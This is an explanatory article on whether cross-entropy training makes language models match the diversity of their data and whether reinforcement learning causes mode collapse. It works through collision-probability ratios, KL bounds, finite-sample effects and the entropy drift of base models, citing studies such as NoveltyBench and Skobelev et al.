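# Does cross-entropy training match the diversity of its data, and is reinforcement learning the main cause of mode collapse in language models?

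## What does it mean for a model's output diversity to be calibrated?

A large language model draws each reply at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The model's output diversity is how much those answers differ from one another. Often they hardly differ. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o five times for the best car to get in 2023, and it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. Low output diversity is a nuisance for people who want story ideas and a more serious problem for researchers who use models to stand in for survey respondents, since real respondents disagree.

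Many language models tend to repeat the same few answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and ran each prompt eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, whereas 31% of people who list trees put oak first. This comparison is loose because the human figures come from American undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all responses, and when the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of responses were "serendipity". These figures pool all the models, so they reflect both how often one model repeats itself and how often different models agree. Repetition within a model varies: one version of DeepSeek's V3 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories, while a later version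 did so in only 7. On the NoveltyBench leaderboard of March 2025, the leading models averaged fewer than four meaningfully different answers in ten tries.

### Sampling and temperature

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

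Temperature is a number that divides the model's token scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Near 0, sampling almost always picks the most likely token, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more probable. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5%. Samples drawn this way will be less diverse than the model's original distribution. Top-p sampling also reduces diversity, because it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p.

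Experimenters therefore tend to sample at temperature 1, but services do not always apply the temperature requested. When Parikh requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 services showed no change in how much the answers varied, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Raising the temperature also does little when a model has put nearly all its probability on one answer. If one of two tokens has a probability of 99.9%, temperature 1.5 lowers that only to 99.0%. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the essayist Gwern's website, even calls the setting useless for such models.

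### The training stages

Training sets these probabilities in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text by minimizing cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it gives to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. Developers may subdivide this stage. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, lists pretraining, midtraining and a long-context extension in its table of contents.

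All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT keeps the cross-entropy objective but changes the data to prompts paired with chosen example responses. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the SFT mix for an earlier open model held 939,104 prompts, some from existing instruction datasets and some synthetic.

The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons so that it can score new responses. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving far from the reference model, the version from which this stage started. Dierking,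 Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the objective as expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Many recent pipelines end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule-based checker. The checker might compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution.

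Pre-training and SFT use cross-entropy, while RLHF and RLVR use a reward. DPO is harder to classify. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF without a reinforcement learning optimizer, so strictly speaking it is preference tuning but not reinforcement learning. The claim that "RL causes collapse" therefore has two readings. On the narrow reading, collapse comes from reinforcement learning proper, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, so a model post-trained only with SFT and DPO should not collapse. On the broad reading, any training toward preferences or rewards causes collapse, including DPO. An experiment in which DPO reduces a model's diversity supports only the broad reading. *Generative AI mode collapse* makes a still broader claim, attributing the loss of diversity to "RLHF or instruction-tuning".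 Since instruction-tuning often just means SFT, that claim covers almost all of post-training.

### Collision probability and the ratio R

To say that a model varies too little, we need to measure the diversity of both the model and whatever it should resemble. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, C is the sum of their squares.

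If people choose among three answers to a survey question in shares of 50, 30 and 20%, two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is the collision probability. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target distribution, the distribution of responses the model is supposed to match. Here the target is the distribution of people's answers.

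| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Collision probability | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the target) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 1 |
| A narrow model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.54 | 1.42 |
| An even-handed model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.88 |

Calibrated diversity means R = 1. The narrow model has R above 1, which indicates mode collapse (the mode of a distribution is its most frequent value). The even-handed model has R below 1, which indicates over-dispersion. This is also an error, because a simulated poll built on that model would overstate support for answer C by 13 points. The inverse of the collision probability C is the number of equally likely answers that would produce collisions at the same rate. That number is 2.6 for the people, 1.9 for the narrow model and 3 for the even-handed model.

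R measures only spread. A model that chose A, B and C in shares of 20, 30 and 50% would have R = 1 but still misrepresent what people think. Matching the whole distribution is a stricter requirement, and a model that meets it also has calibrated diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove a bound on how far the two collision probabilities can differ when the match is only close.

Squaring also makes rare answers count very little. A thousand different answers that equally share 10% of the probability add just 0.00001 to C, so a model can be collapsed by this measure and still have a long tail of unusual answers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports this pattern in about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive, but large enough samples included novel ones. Other measures give the tail more weight. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues,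 2025) uses the exponential of the entropy, which is also an effective number of answers. This number is 2.8 for the people in the table and 2.2 for the narrow model, a ratio of about 1.26, compared with 1.42 for the collision measure.

Two long answers almost never match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues score their similarity from 0 to 1 instead of checking whether they are the same. C then becomes the expected similarity of two independent answers, and the definition of R does not change.

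### Calibrated to what?

A model that recommends a RAV4 five times out of five has collapsed if it is meant to reflect a population, but it may be calibrated to a single consistent adviser. Zhang and colleagues note that any one person would probably repeat the same recommendation, while a population would name many cars. For other prompts, the correct distribution is clear. A fair 20-sided die has a collision probability of exactly 0.05. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o roll an imaginary one, the results were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five fair rolls fall within a range that narrow about once in ninety attempts.

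Each training stage sets a different target. In pre-training, the target is text from the web and other sources, including whatever tends to follow a given question there. In SFT, it is the curated replies. If the curators supplied one polished reply per prompt, a model that reproduces it every time is perfectly calibrated to its training data, but it would be badly collapsed as a simulation of a national electorate. Even "people" is too vague a target. When asked to name a country, 66% of the American students behind Parikh's human figures named the United States, whereas the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others, with no country getting more than 31%. The models are over-dispersed relative to those students, but they could well be under-dispersed relative to a worldwide sample.

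A developer may also choose a target. Dierking and colleagues propose a "pluralism target", a stated distribution of how often each perspective should appear in a model's responses to a contested question. They accept that a narrow default can be useful, as long as the model adapts once a user's needs are clear.

The more familiar kind of calibration in machine learning concerns confidence. A model has calibrated confidence if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns its answer an 80% chance of being right. Calibrated diversity concerns how spread out the answers are, not whether they are true. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the target puts all its weight on Canberra, so any variety is a mistake. But a model that always answered "Sydney" would also have R = 1, because it too gives only one answer. Conversely, a model might estimate correctly that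 30% of people prefer answer B and never give B as its own answer.

### Measures that disagree

The choice of similarity score matters as much as the choice of target. Lexical measures compare wording, semantic measures compare meaning, and structural measures compare how answers are organized. Two essays can make the same argument without sharing a sentence, and two programs can have the same structure but different variable names.

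Many studies rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that another model computes to represent a text's meaning. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that 20 to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas also exceed 0.8, because they answer the same prompt. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found plenty of repetition when they read for content. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. Neither study has a set of human answers to the same prompts,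 so we can't compute R for either.

Differences in form can also look like differences in content when measured with embeddings. In a pilot for his census, Parikh found that wordiness and formatting had made Baidu's ernie-4.5 appear to be the clearest outlier in content on an embedding measure. With one-word answers, it ranked in the more conformist half of the models.

Even whether diversity appears to be rising or falling over time depends on how it is measured. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found their answers growing more alike. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. Wright and colleagues broke the responses of 27 models on 155 topics into separate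 factual claims and found that the variety of claims rose over three years, though it was lower for every model than for a baseline of 40 web pages from a Google search. The two results are compatible because Patel and colleagues compared single answers from different models, while Wright and colleagues counted the claims that one model makes across 200 differently worded prompts. Neither quantity is the diversity of one model's answers to one fixed prompt.

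### Three explanations

The argument over what causes mode collapse goes back to 2022. One explanation, given in *Generative AI mode collapse*, is reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Training toward a reward favors the best-scoring kind of answer, so the alternatives become rarer. Skobelev and colleagues point instead to a shortage of data from the relevant domain. They argue that cross-entropy training draws a model toward the diversity of its data, so a model that misses the diversity of some population has not yet seen enough of that population's answers. A third explanation is narrow data in supervised fine-tuning. If the example responses share one style, or come from another chatbot that had already collapsed, a model that learns them well will be narrow too. These causes could all operate in the same model. In both the data-shortage and narrow-data explanations, cross-entropy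 training works as it should, and the problem is either too few relevant examples or too many narrow ones.

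## Does minimizing cross-entropy force a model to match the diversity of its data?

A model trained with cross-entropy matches the diversity of its data if the loss reaches its minimum. For models that only come close to the minimum, Skobelev and colleagues prove a more useful result, that the excess loss limits how far the collision probability can be from its target. How much this result explains about real models depends on the size of the excess loss, the length of the answers and whose answers the training data contain.

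### What cross-entropy measures

Write p(a) for the share of answer a in the data and q(a) for the model's probability of that answer. When a turns up in the training text, the loss is −ln q(a). An answer to which the model gave a 50% chance costs 0.69, and one to which it gave a 1% chance costs 4.61. These figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Cross-entropy averages the cost over answers drawn from p, and it splits into two parts:

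−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) is the entropy of the data, and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)] is the forward KL divergence. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes the KL term as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from p with a code optimized for q. The entropy does not depend on the model, so training can reduce only the KL term.

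That term is never negative. For every positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(a)/p(a) and averaging over p gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(a) − Σ p(a) ≤ 0, where the sums run over the answers that occur in the data. Equality requires q(a) = p(a) for every answer. Cross-entropy therefore has exactly one minimum, where the model reproduces the whole distribution, including its diversity. The same holds for supervised fine-tuning, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes as minimizing the forward KL between the demonstrated answers and the model's.

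In the survey example, people choose A, B and C in shares of 50, 30 and 20%, so the entropy is 1.030 nats. The narrow model (70, 20 and 10%) has a cross-entropy of 1.122 nats, so its KL divergence is 0.092. The uniform model, which gives each answer a probability of one third, has a KL divergence of 0.069, so it fits the data slightly better.

### Why dropping an answer is expensive

If a model gives answer C a probability of one in a thousand and divides the rest between A and B in the same ratio as the people do, its KL is 0.88 nats, almost ten times that of the narrow model. At one in a million the KL is 2.26 nats, and at zero it is infinite, because the loss on anyone who answers C is then −ln 0. Reverse KL, which swaps p and q, averages over the model's answers instead of the people's, so a model that never produces C has a reverse KL of only 0.22 nats.

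For this reason textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that the loss on an observed word grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so a model that can't identify which words are impossible does better by leaving some probability on all of them. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use the loss on reference documents as their measure of diversity, since a model can achieve a low loss only by covering most of what the documents contain.

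Forward KL only lightly penalizes the opposite mistake, which is giving probability to answers that never occur in the data. It has no term for those answers, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It penalizes them only indirectly, because their probability has to come from the real answers. If a model gives 20% to a fourth answer that nobody chose and scales the other three down, its KL is 0.22 and its R is 0.75.

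But a model can cover every answer and still have the wrong diversity. The narrow model covers all three answers and has a modest KL, but it is collapsed, with R = 1.42. To rule out such collapse, we need a bound on the collision probability itself.

### A bound on the collision gap

Theorem 1 of Skobelev and colleagues states that for any two distributions p and q, and any similarity score between 0 and 1,

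|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof goes as follows.

1. Since C is the expected similarity of two independent answers, C(p) and C(q) are expectations of the same score over two different distributions of pairs.
2. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The expectation of a score between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than this distance. The worst case is a score of 1 on all the pairs that are likelier under one distribution, and 0 on the rest.
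3. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2), where the KL is the one between the two distributions of pairs.
4. The two answers in a pair are independent, so the KL for pairs is exactly twice the KL for single answers. The 2 cancels the ½, which leaves √KL(p‖q).

For the narrow model, the collision gap is 0.54 − 0.38 = 0.16. The total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs is 0.24. The gap is about half the bound, which is √0.092 ≈ 0.30.

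A small error in the probabilities generally changes C in proportion to the error, but KL in proportion to the error squared. Because the guarantee therefore depends on the square root of the excess loss, halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter, and a guarantee of 0.05 requires an excess of no more than 0.0025 nats. Actual gaps tend to be much smaller than the guarantee. Skobelev and colleagues checked a related bound, built from squared differences in probability, on 150,000 contexts from small models trained on an artificial language. The error in R was 14% of that bound at the median and 98% at most. The KL version also held in every context but was looser.

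The proof doesn't depend on how q was obtained. Cross-entropy matters here only because minimizing it is a direct way to make the KL small. A model trained another way, such as with reinforcement learning, would also have nearly the right diversity if its distribution ended up close to the target.

### The direction of the error

The bound limits the size of the gap and leaves its sign open. To study the sign, Skobelev and colleagues imagine fitting the model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. The fitted distribution q is then random. Call its average over fits p + b, where b is the bias. The expected collision probability is the expected sum of squares of q, and for any random vector this equals the sum of squares of the average plus the total variance. Expanding the square of p + b and dividing by C(p) gives

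E[R] = 1 + [variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)] / C(p)

The variance and the squared bias are sums of squares, so they can only increase R. The remaining term, the target-bias alignment, is the only one that can make a model too varied. The biases sum to zero because both distributions sum to one, and the alignment is negative whenever the model on average moves probability from popular answers to unpopular ones.

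A small calculation illustrates all three. Suppose a learner sees the answers of ten people drawn from the 50/30/20 population. It may copy the shares in its sample, or start from a prior belief that counts as much as 15 more answers. The terms below have not yet been divided by C(p) = 0.38.

| Starting belief | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copies the sample) | 0.062 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
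| Even shares | 0.010 | 0.017 | −0.056 | 0.92 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.010 | 0.022 | +0.060 | 1.24 |

The learner with no prior belief is unbiased but still too narrow on average, because a sample of ten answers tends to be slightly less diverse than the population it comes from. A prior that treats the answers equally outweighs this effect and makes the learner over-dispersed, while a prior that favors A makes the collapse worse. With 1,000 answers instead of ten, all three learners have an expected R within 1% of 1. Finite-sample error can therefore make a model either too narrow or too diverse, and it shrinks as the data grow.

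Before any fine-tuning, the alignment is positive if a model's answer matches a random person's answer more often than two people's answers match each other. Two people match with probability 0.38. The 70/20/10 start matches a person with probability 0.43, so its alignment is positive, and the even start does so with probability 0.33, so its alignment is negative. The sign can change later, and in the synthetic-language experiments of Skobelev and colleagues it changed with the amount of data. If the target is uniform, like a fair die, the alignment is exactly zero, so any error makes the model too repetitive.

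In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (October 2026), Zucchet and Linderman prove that once cross-entropy training has settled, a model's average entropy is at least as high as the data's. At a stationary point of the loss, scaling all of the model's token scores by a factor very close to 1 doesn't change the loss to first order. This condition implies that the model's average entropy equals its average cross-entropy on the training data. Since cross-entropy is the data's entropy plus the KL, the model's average entropy exceeds the data's by exactly the KL, so a model that can't fit its data ends up too uncertain. Zucchet and Linderman compared entropy with loss in OLMo 2 models of several sizes and found the two nearly equal on whatever data each model was last trained on, both after pre-training and after supervised fine-tuning.

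The two results are compatible because Zucchet and Linderman compare the model with its training sample, averaged over contexts, whereas the decomposition compares it with the population behind the sample. The learner that copies ten answers matches its sample perfectly and so has the same entropy, but the sample is less varied than the population. Too little capacity therefore spreads a model's outputs, while memorizing a small sample narrows them. The sampling effect should be small in pre-training on a vast corpus, so over-dispersion is the more likely error there. Sampling error matters more in fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.

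### Does training have to reach the minimum?

The theorem is only useful when the KL is small, which requires enough data, enough capacity and successful optimization. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) remark in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model with q = p would need prohibitively large training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that the KL depends on the true probabilities of the data, which nobody knows. Developers can therefore measure a model's cross-entropy, but they can't tell how much of it is the entropy of the text and how much is the model's error.

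A local minimum of the loss can also constrain how far the model's probabilities differ from the data's. Kalai and colleagues take all the answers whose probability exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to that factor is the model's total probability for these answers minus the data's. For the narrow model and answer A, the derivative is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so lowering the probability of A would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment is not at a local minimum until the difference is zero.

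Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this kind of argument to answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They prove that a model has calibrated confidence over such groups exactly when no adjustment from a matching family would lower its loss. They assume that pre-training reaches this state, and argue that this is plausible when the adjustment is easy to learn, since training should not leave easy improvements unused. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) stresses that the loss must be measured on new data. Older image classifiers memorized small training sets and could be far from optimal on new images, but for models trained on massive datasets, the training loss is nearly the same as the loss on new data.

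Calibrated confidence also limits collapse if the calibration covers every answer, not just the most likely one. Suppose everyone answers A to one question and B to another, and a model can't tell the questions apart. If the model gives A and B 50% each on both questions, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its collision probability is 0.5 on each question, while the people's is 1. In general, a fully calibrated model gives each group of prompts that it treats alike the average of their true distributions, and averaging distributions can't raise the average collision probability. Such a model may be too varied, but on average over prompts it can't be collapsed relative to the data it is calibrated to.

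A model could still collapse on particular kinds of prompts, because the loss is an average over all the training text. If survey questions make up one millionth of that text, an error of one nat on every one of them adds only one millionth of a nat to the overall loss. A model could therefore be very close to the minimum loss overall but far from it on surveys. The data-shortage explanation of mode collapse relies on this difference between overall loss and loss on a single domain, since the theorem applies to each domain separately.

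### Long answers

The KL in the theorem is for a complete answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the sum of the errors at each token, averaged over answers drawn from the data. If the mean error per token is ε and the mean length is L, the bound becomes √(Lε). With ε = 0.01 nats, the bound on the collision gap is 0.1 for a one-token answer, 0.5 at 25 tokens and 1 at 100 tokens. A bound of 1 is uninformative, because two probabilities can't differ by more than that. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a bound that stays below 1 at every length, but at 100 tokens it still allows a gap of 0.93. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for a 500-token essay, the error per token would have to fall to 0.00002 nats.

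Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, used Pinsker's inequality to bound how far the entropy of generated text can be from the model's loss on real text. They also showed that this bound can't be improved in the worst case, so a model with a tiny error per token may generate text with quite different statistics. As Cao and colleagues state the bound, the entropy at the t-th token can differ from the loss by as much as ε + √(εt). Braverman and colleagues found that the generated text was too varied. GPT-2's effective number of choices per word was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 in its own long outputs.

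Whether error must build up like this depends on the model's capacity. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners that imitate an expert's sequences of actions, of which next-token prediction is a special case. They proved that if some setting of the model can represent the expert exactly, training with log loss gives an error bound that doesn't depend on sequence length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) state this result for text in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. With M candidate models and n training sequences, the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the target's distributions over whole sequences is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the collision gap is at most twice the Hellinger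 distance. So with enough data, a sufficiently expressive model would match the diversity of long answers as well as short ones.

For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln M, the log of the number of possible settings, is about 11 billion, and the guarantee becomes informative only beyond roughly 90 billion training sequences. Real networks learn from far fewer, so the guarantee is too loose to predict their behavior. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the error can depend on sequence length if no setting of the model can represent the target. In their example, the best available model has a squared distance of at most ε² from the target, but next-token training produces one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length.

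Evidence also suggests that a large KL over a whole answer does less harm than it might seem. Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of the data's responses to which a model gives less than 1/N of their true probability. They prove that this share is at most KL/ln(N/e), and that maximum-likelihood training can make it small even when the KL is large. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL grew linearly with sequence length, but the share of badly underweighted responses did not grow. The training objective therefore keeps models from dropping long responses better than this bound alone would suggest.

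A model with good coverage can still repeat itself. For example, the data might contain a million equally likely stories for a prompt, while the model draws from all of them 90% of the time and from a fixed set of 1,000 of them the other 10%. No story loses more than a tenth of its probability, so coverage is nearly perfect. The KL is 0.10 nats for the whole story, or 0.0002 per token if a story has 500 tokens. Yet R is 11, because the collision probability is about one in 91,000 for the model and one in a million for the data. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the absolute gap between the two probabilities, here only 0.00001.

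The bound on R itself is |R − 1| ≤ √KL(p‖q)/C(p), where 1/C(p) is the effective number of answers in the target. This number is 2.6 for the three-answer survey and a million for the stories, so guaranteeing that R is within 10% of 1 for the stories would need a KL below 10⁻¹⁴. Skobelev and colleagues call this relative bound "usually vacuous" for whole sequences. Scoring similarity instead of exact matches helps somewhat. If two human answers have an expected similarity of 0.4, the factor 1/C(p) falls to 2.5, though the KL still grows with length.

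R = 11 can also make the loss of diversity sound more noticeable than it is. Two stories from that model are almost never the same, so a reader who asked for ten would not notice any repetition.

### Which distribution the model matches

The target in the theorem is whatever distribution the training data came from. A fine-tuning set with one polished reply per prompt has a collision probability of 1. If training brings the KL down to 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the model's collision probability is at least 0.9. The survey population's is 0.38, so R is at least 2.4. The model must therefore be collapsed relative to people, by the same inequality that rules out collapse relative to diverse data.

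A small KL implies a small collision gap, but a small collision gap does not imply a small KL. For example, a model that reverses the survey shares has R = 1 and a KL of 0.27, three times that of the narrow model. A negative alignment term in the decomposition can also offset the variance and squared bias. Studies that report R moving toward 1 therefore need a separate measure of fit to show that the model has moved closer to the population.

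### Estimation error and the objective's own gap

Preference tuning raises a further possibility, namely that the objective itself has an optimum with the wrong diversity. Write π* for the model that would be optimal under a preference objective and π̂ for the model that training actually produces. Skobelev and colleagues add and subtract the collision probability of π*:

E[C(π̂)] − C(p) = {E[C(π̂)] − C(π*)} + {C(π*) − C(p)}

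The difference between π̂ and π* comes from limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimization, and under suitable conditions it vanishes as the data grow. The difference between π* and the human target p comes from the objective, so more data will not remove it. Splitting the gap between π̂ and p into these two parts is an identity that holds for any three numbers, not a finding. Skobelev and colleagues state that they do not establish that π* is more concentrated than human responses. Whether it is depends on the reward, the reference model and the target, and has to be worked out from the mathematics of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

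The same subtraction works for supervised fine-tuning, with the distribution of the example replies in place of π*. A shortage of relevant data then contributes to the estimation error, and narrow example replies contribute to the part that remains. Either cause alone could produce a collision gap of 0.16. A single measurement of the gap can't distinguish them, but measuring it again after training on more data from the same source can, because only the estimation error should shrink.

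## How close do real models come to that limit?

Real models don't reach the minimum loss, and their output can be too repetitive or too random. Models trained on a few examples tend to be too repetitive, while base models become more random than human writers over long passages. This excess randomness shrinks only slowly as models get larger, and the usual fix reduces diversity.

### Copying a small sample

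Suppose a model sees m people's answers to a question and copies their frequencies. Drawing two answers from this model amounts to picking two of the m people at random, where the same person may come up twice. With probability 1/m it is the same person, and the answers match for certain. Otherwise the picks are two different people, whose answers match with probability C. The model's expected collision probability is therefore

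1/m + (1 − 1/m)C = C + (1 − C)/m

If a population has four equally common answers, C is 0.25. The expected R is 4 with one observed answer, 1.3 with ten and 1.03 with a hundred.

In general, the expected R is 1 + (1/C − 1)/m, so a more varied target needs more data. Bringing R down to 1.1 takes 30 observations when the target has four effective answers, and about 10,000 when it has a thousand. Skobelev and colleagues, who derive the formula, stress that m counts only the examples that bear on the prompt. A million survey responses spread evenly over 100,000 questions give ten observations per question.

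Small errors also multiply along a sequence. In one of their illustrations, a text consists of 50 successive choices, each among 100 equally likely options, with every choice estimated from 1,000 observations. R is 1.099 for a single choice but about 112 for the whole text.

A neural network applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so it can do much better than this with few examples per prompt. But this sharing introduces bias, so the formula no longer holds exactly.

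### An artificial language

Skobelev and colleagues measured the bias and sampling error of small transformers by training them on artificial languages with known probabilities. The first language has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and each token depends on the 16 before it. The transformer can represent this language exactly, so a lack of capacity can't explain any error. They trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes, from 32,000 to a million sequences, and gave every model its own data and random starting weights. Comparing models trained on the same number of sequences separates the variance from the bias.

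The second setting had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The researchers first trained each model to favor 32 common tokens, then fine-tuned it on between 500 and a million examples. The table gives each term of the decomposition, divided by the target's collision probability, before any training on the target language.

| Starting point | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
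| Random weights | 0.07 | 0.83 | −1.65 | 0.24 |
| Favors 32 common tokens | 0.001 | 1.83 | +2.41 | 5.24 |

The starting point did not determine whether trained models were over-dispersed or collapsed. Models that began with random weights were over-dispersed only at the smallest sample sizes. Their alignment term was always negative, but at most sample sizes the variance and squared bias outweighed it, so the models were collapsed on average. Models that began with the 32 favorites still had an R of 4.53 after 500 examples, mainly because each one overweighted the tokens in its own sample. Their alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 examples, and it never accounted for more than 31% of the excess. Most of the collapse in these experiments therefore came from variance and squared bias, and it shrank with more data. The two settings also differ in vocabulary and model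 size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

The KL bound on the collision gap held throughout, but it was too loose to be much use for predicting R. Among the 150,000 contexts that Skobelev and colleagues checked, the lowest KL was 0.035. Even at that KL, the bound allows R to be off by 33 in a typical context of the first language, which has 177 effective choices. The experiments showed R moving toward 1, which the bound alone would not have predicted at these sample sizes.

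### Base models drift toward randomness

The artificial-language tests evaluated models one token at a time, using contexts from the language itself. A model that writes a long passage has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Braverman and colleagues introduced a test for this, now called entropy calibration. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals its average loss on human text.

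GPT-2 failed this test by a wide margin, and so did three other models of its time. The effective number of choices per word rose from 58.3 on real text to 93.1 on the model's own text for one, from 29.8 to 49.4 for another, and from 28.1 to 34.7 for a third. This is compatible with Zucchet and Linderman's finding that entropy and loss nearly agree after training, because their result concerns contexts from the training data, whereas here the contexts are the model's own output.

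Braverman and colleagues use a toy model to show how a tiny error can have such a large effect. The model writes perfect text of T words, except that before each word it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. For T = 1,000, its excess loss is at most about 0.001 nats per word, because cross-entropy is averaged over human text, which never makes that switch. Yet about 63% of the model's own texts have switched by the end, and random words make up about 37% of everything it writes.

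### How much scale helps

Cao and colleagues asked whether larger models and more data would stop the drift. They began with a simple theory in which rare tokens cause it. In this theory, the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and a model trained on m tokens generates tokens with the same frequencies as in its training data. If the model generates a token that occurred exactly once in training, the unfamiliar context makes it switch to a distribution with higher entropy.

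The chance of derailing at each step is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occurred only once. For a large sample of size m, this share is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so eight times the data halves the risk. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and extra data hardly helps, because new rare tokens keep appearing as the sample grows. When the risk per step is small, the expected entropy rises linearly with the length of the text.

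Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution, and had it generate up to 1,024 more. For stories and code, the model also received the writing prompt or problem. There were 5,000 examples of each kind. They then fitted a power law in model size to the gap between entropy and loss.

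| Data | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that the error is inversely proportional to the tenth root of scale. Cutting the error to a tenth would then require 10¹⁰ times as much data, far more text than exists. At −0.3, the rough figure for code, the same improvement takes about 2,200 times as much. The exponents were fitted to model size, so these conversions assume that developers increase data in proportion to model size.

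The evidence that theory matches measurement comes from only three datasets, and code differs from prose in other ways besides its share of rare tokens. The newer families also improve faster with size than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect this is due to a late phase of pre-training on cleaner, less diverse text, but the developers of three of the four families have not published the details needed to check.

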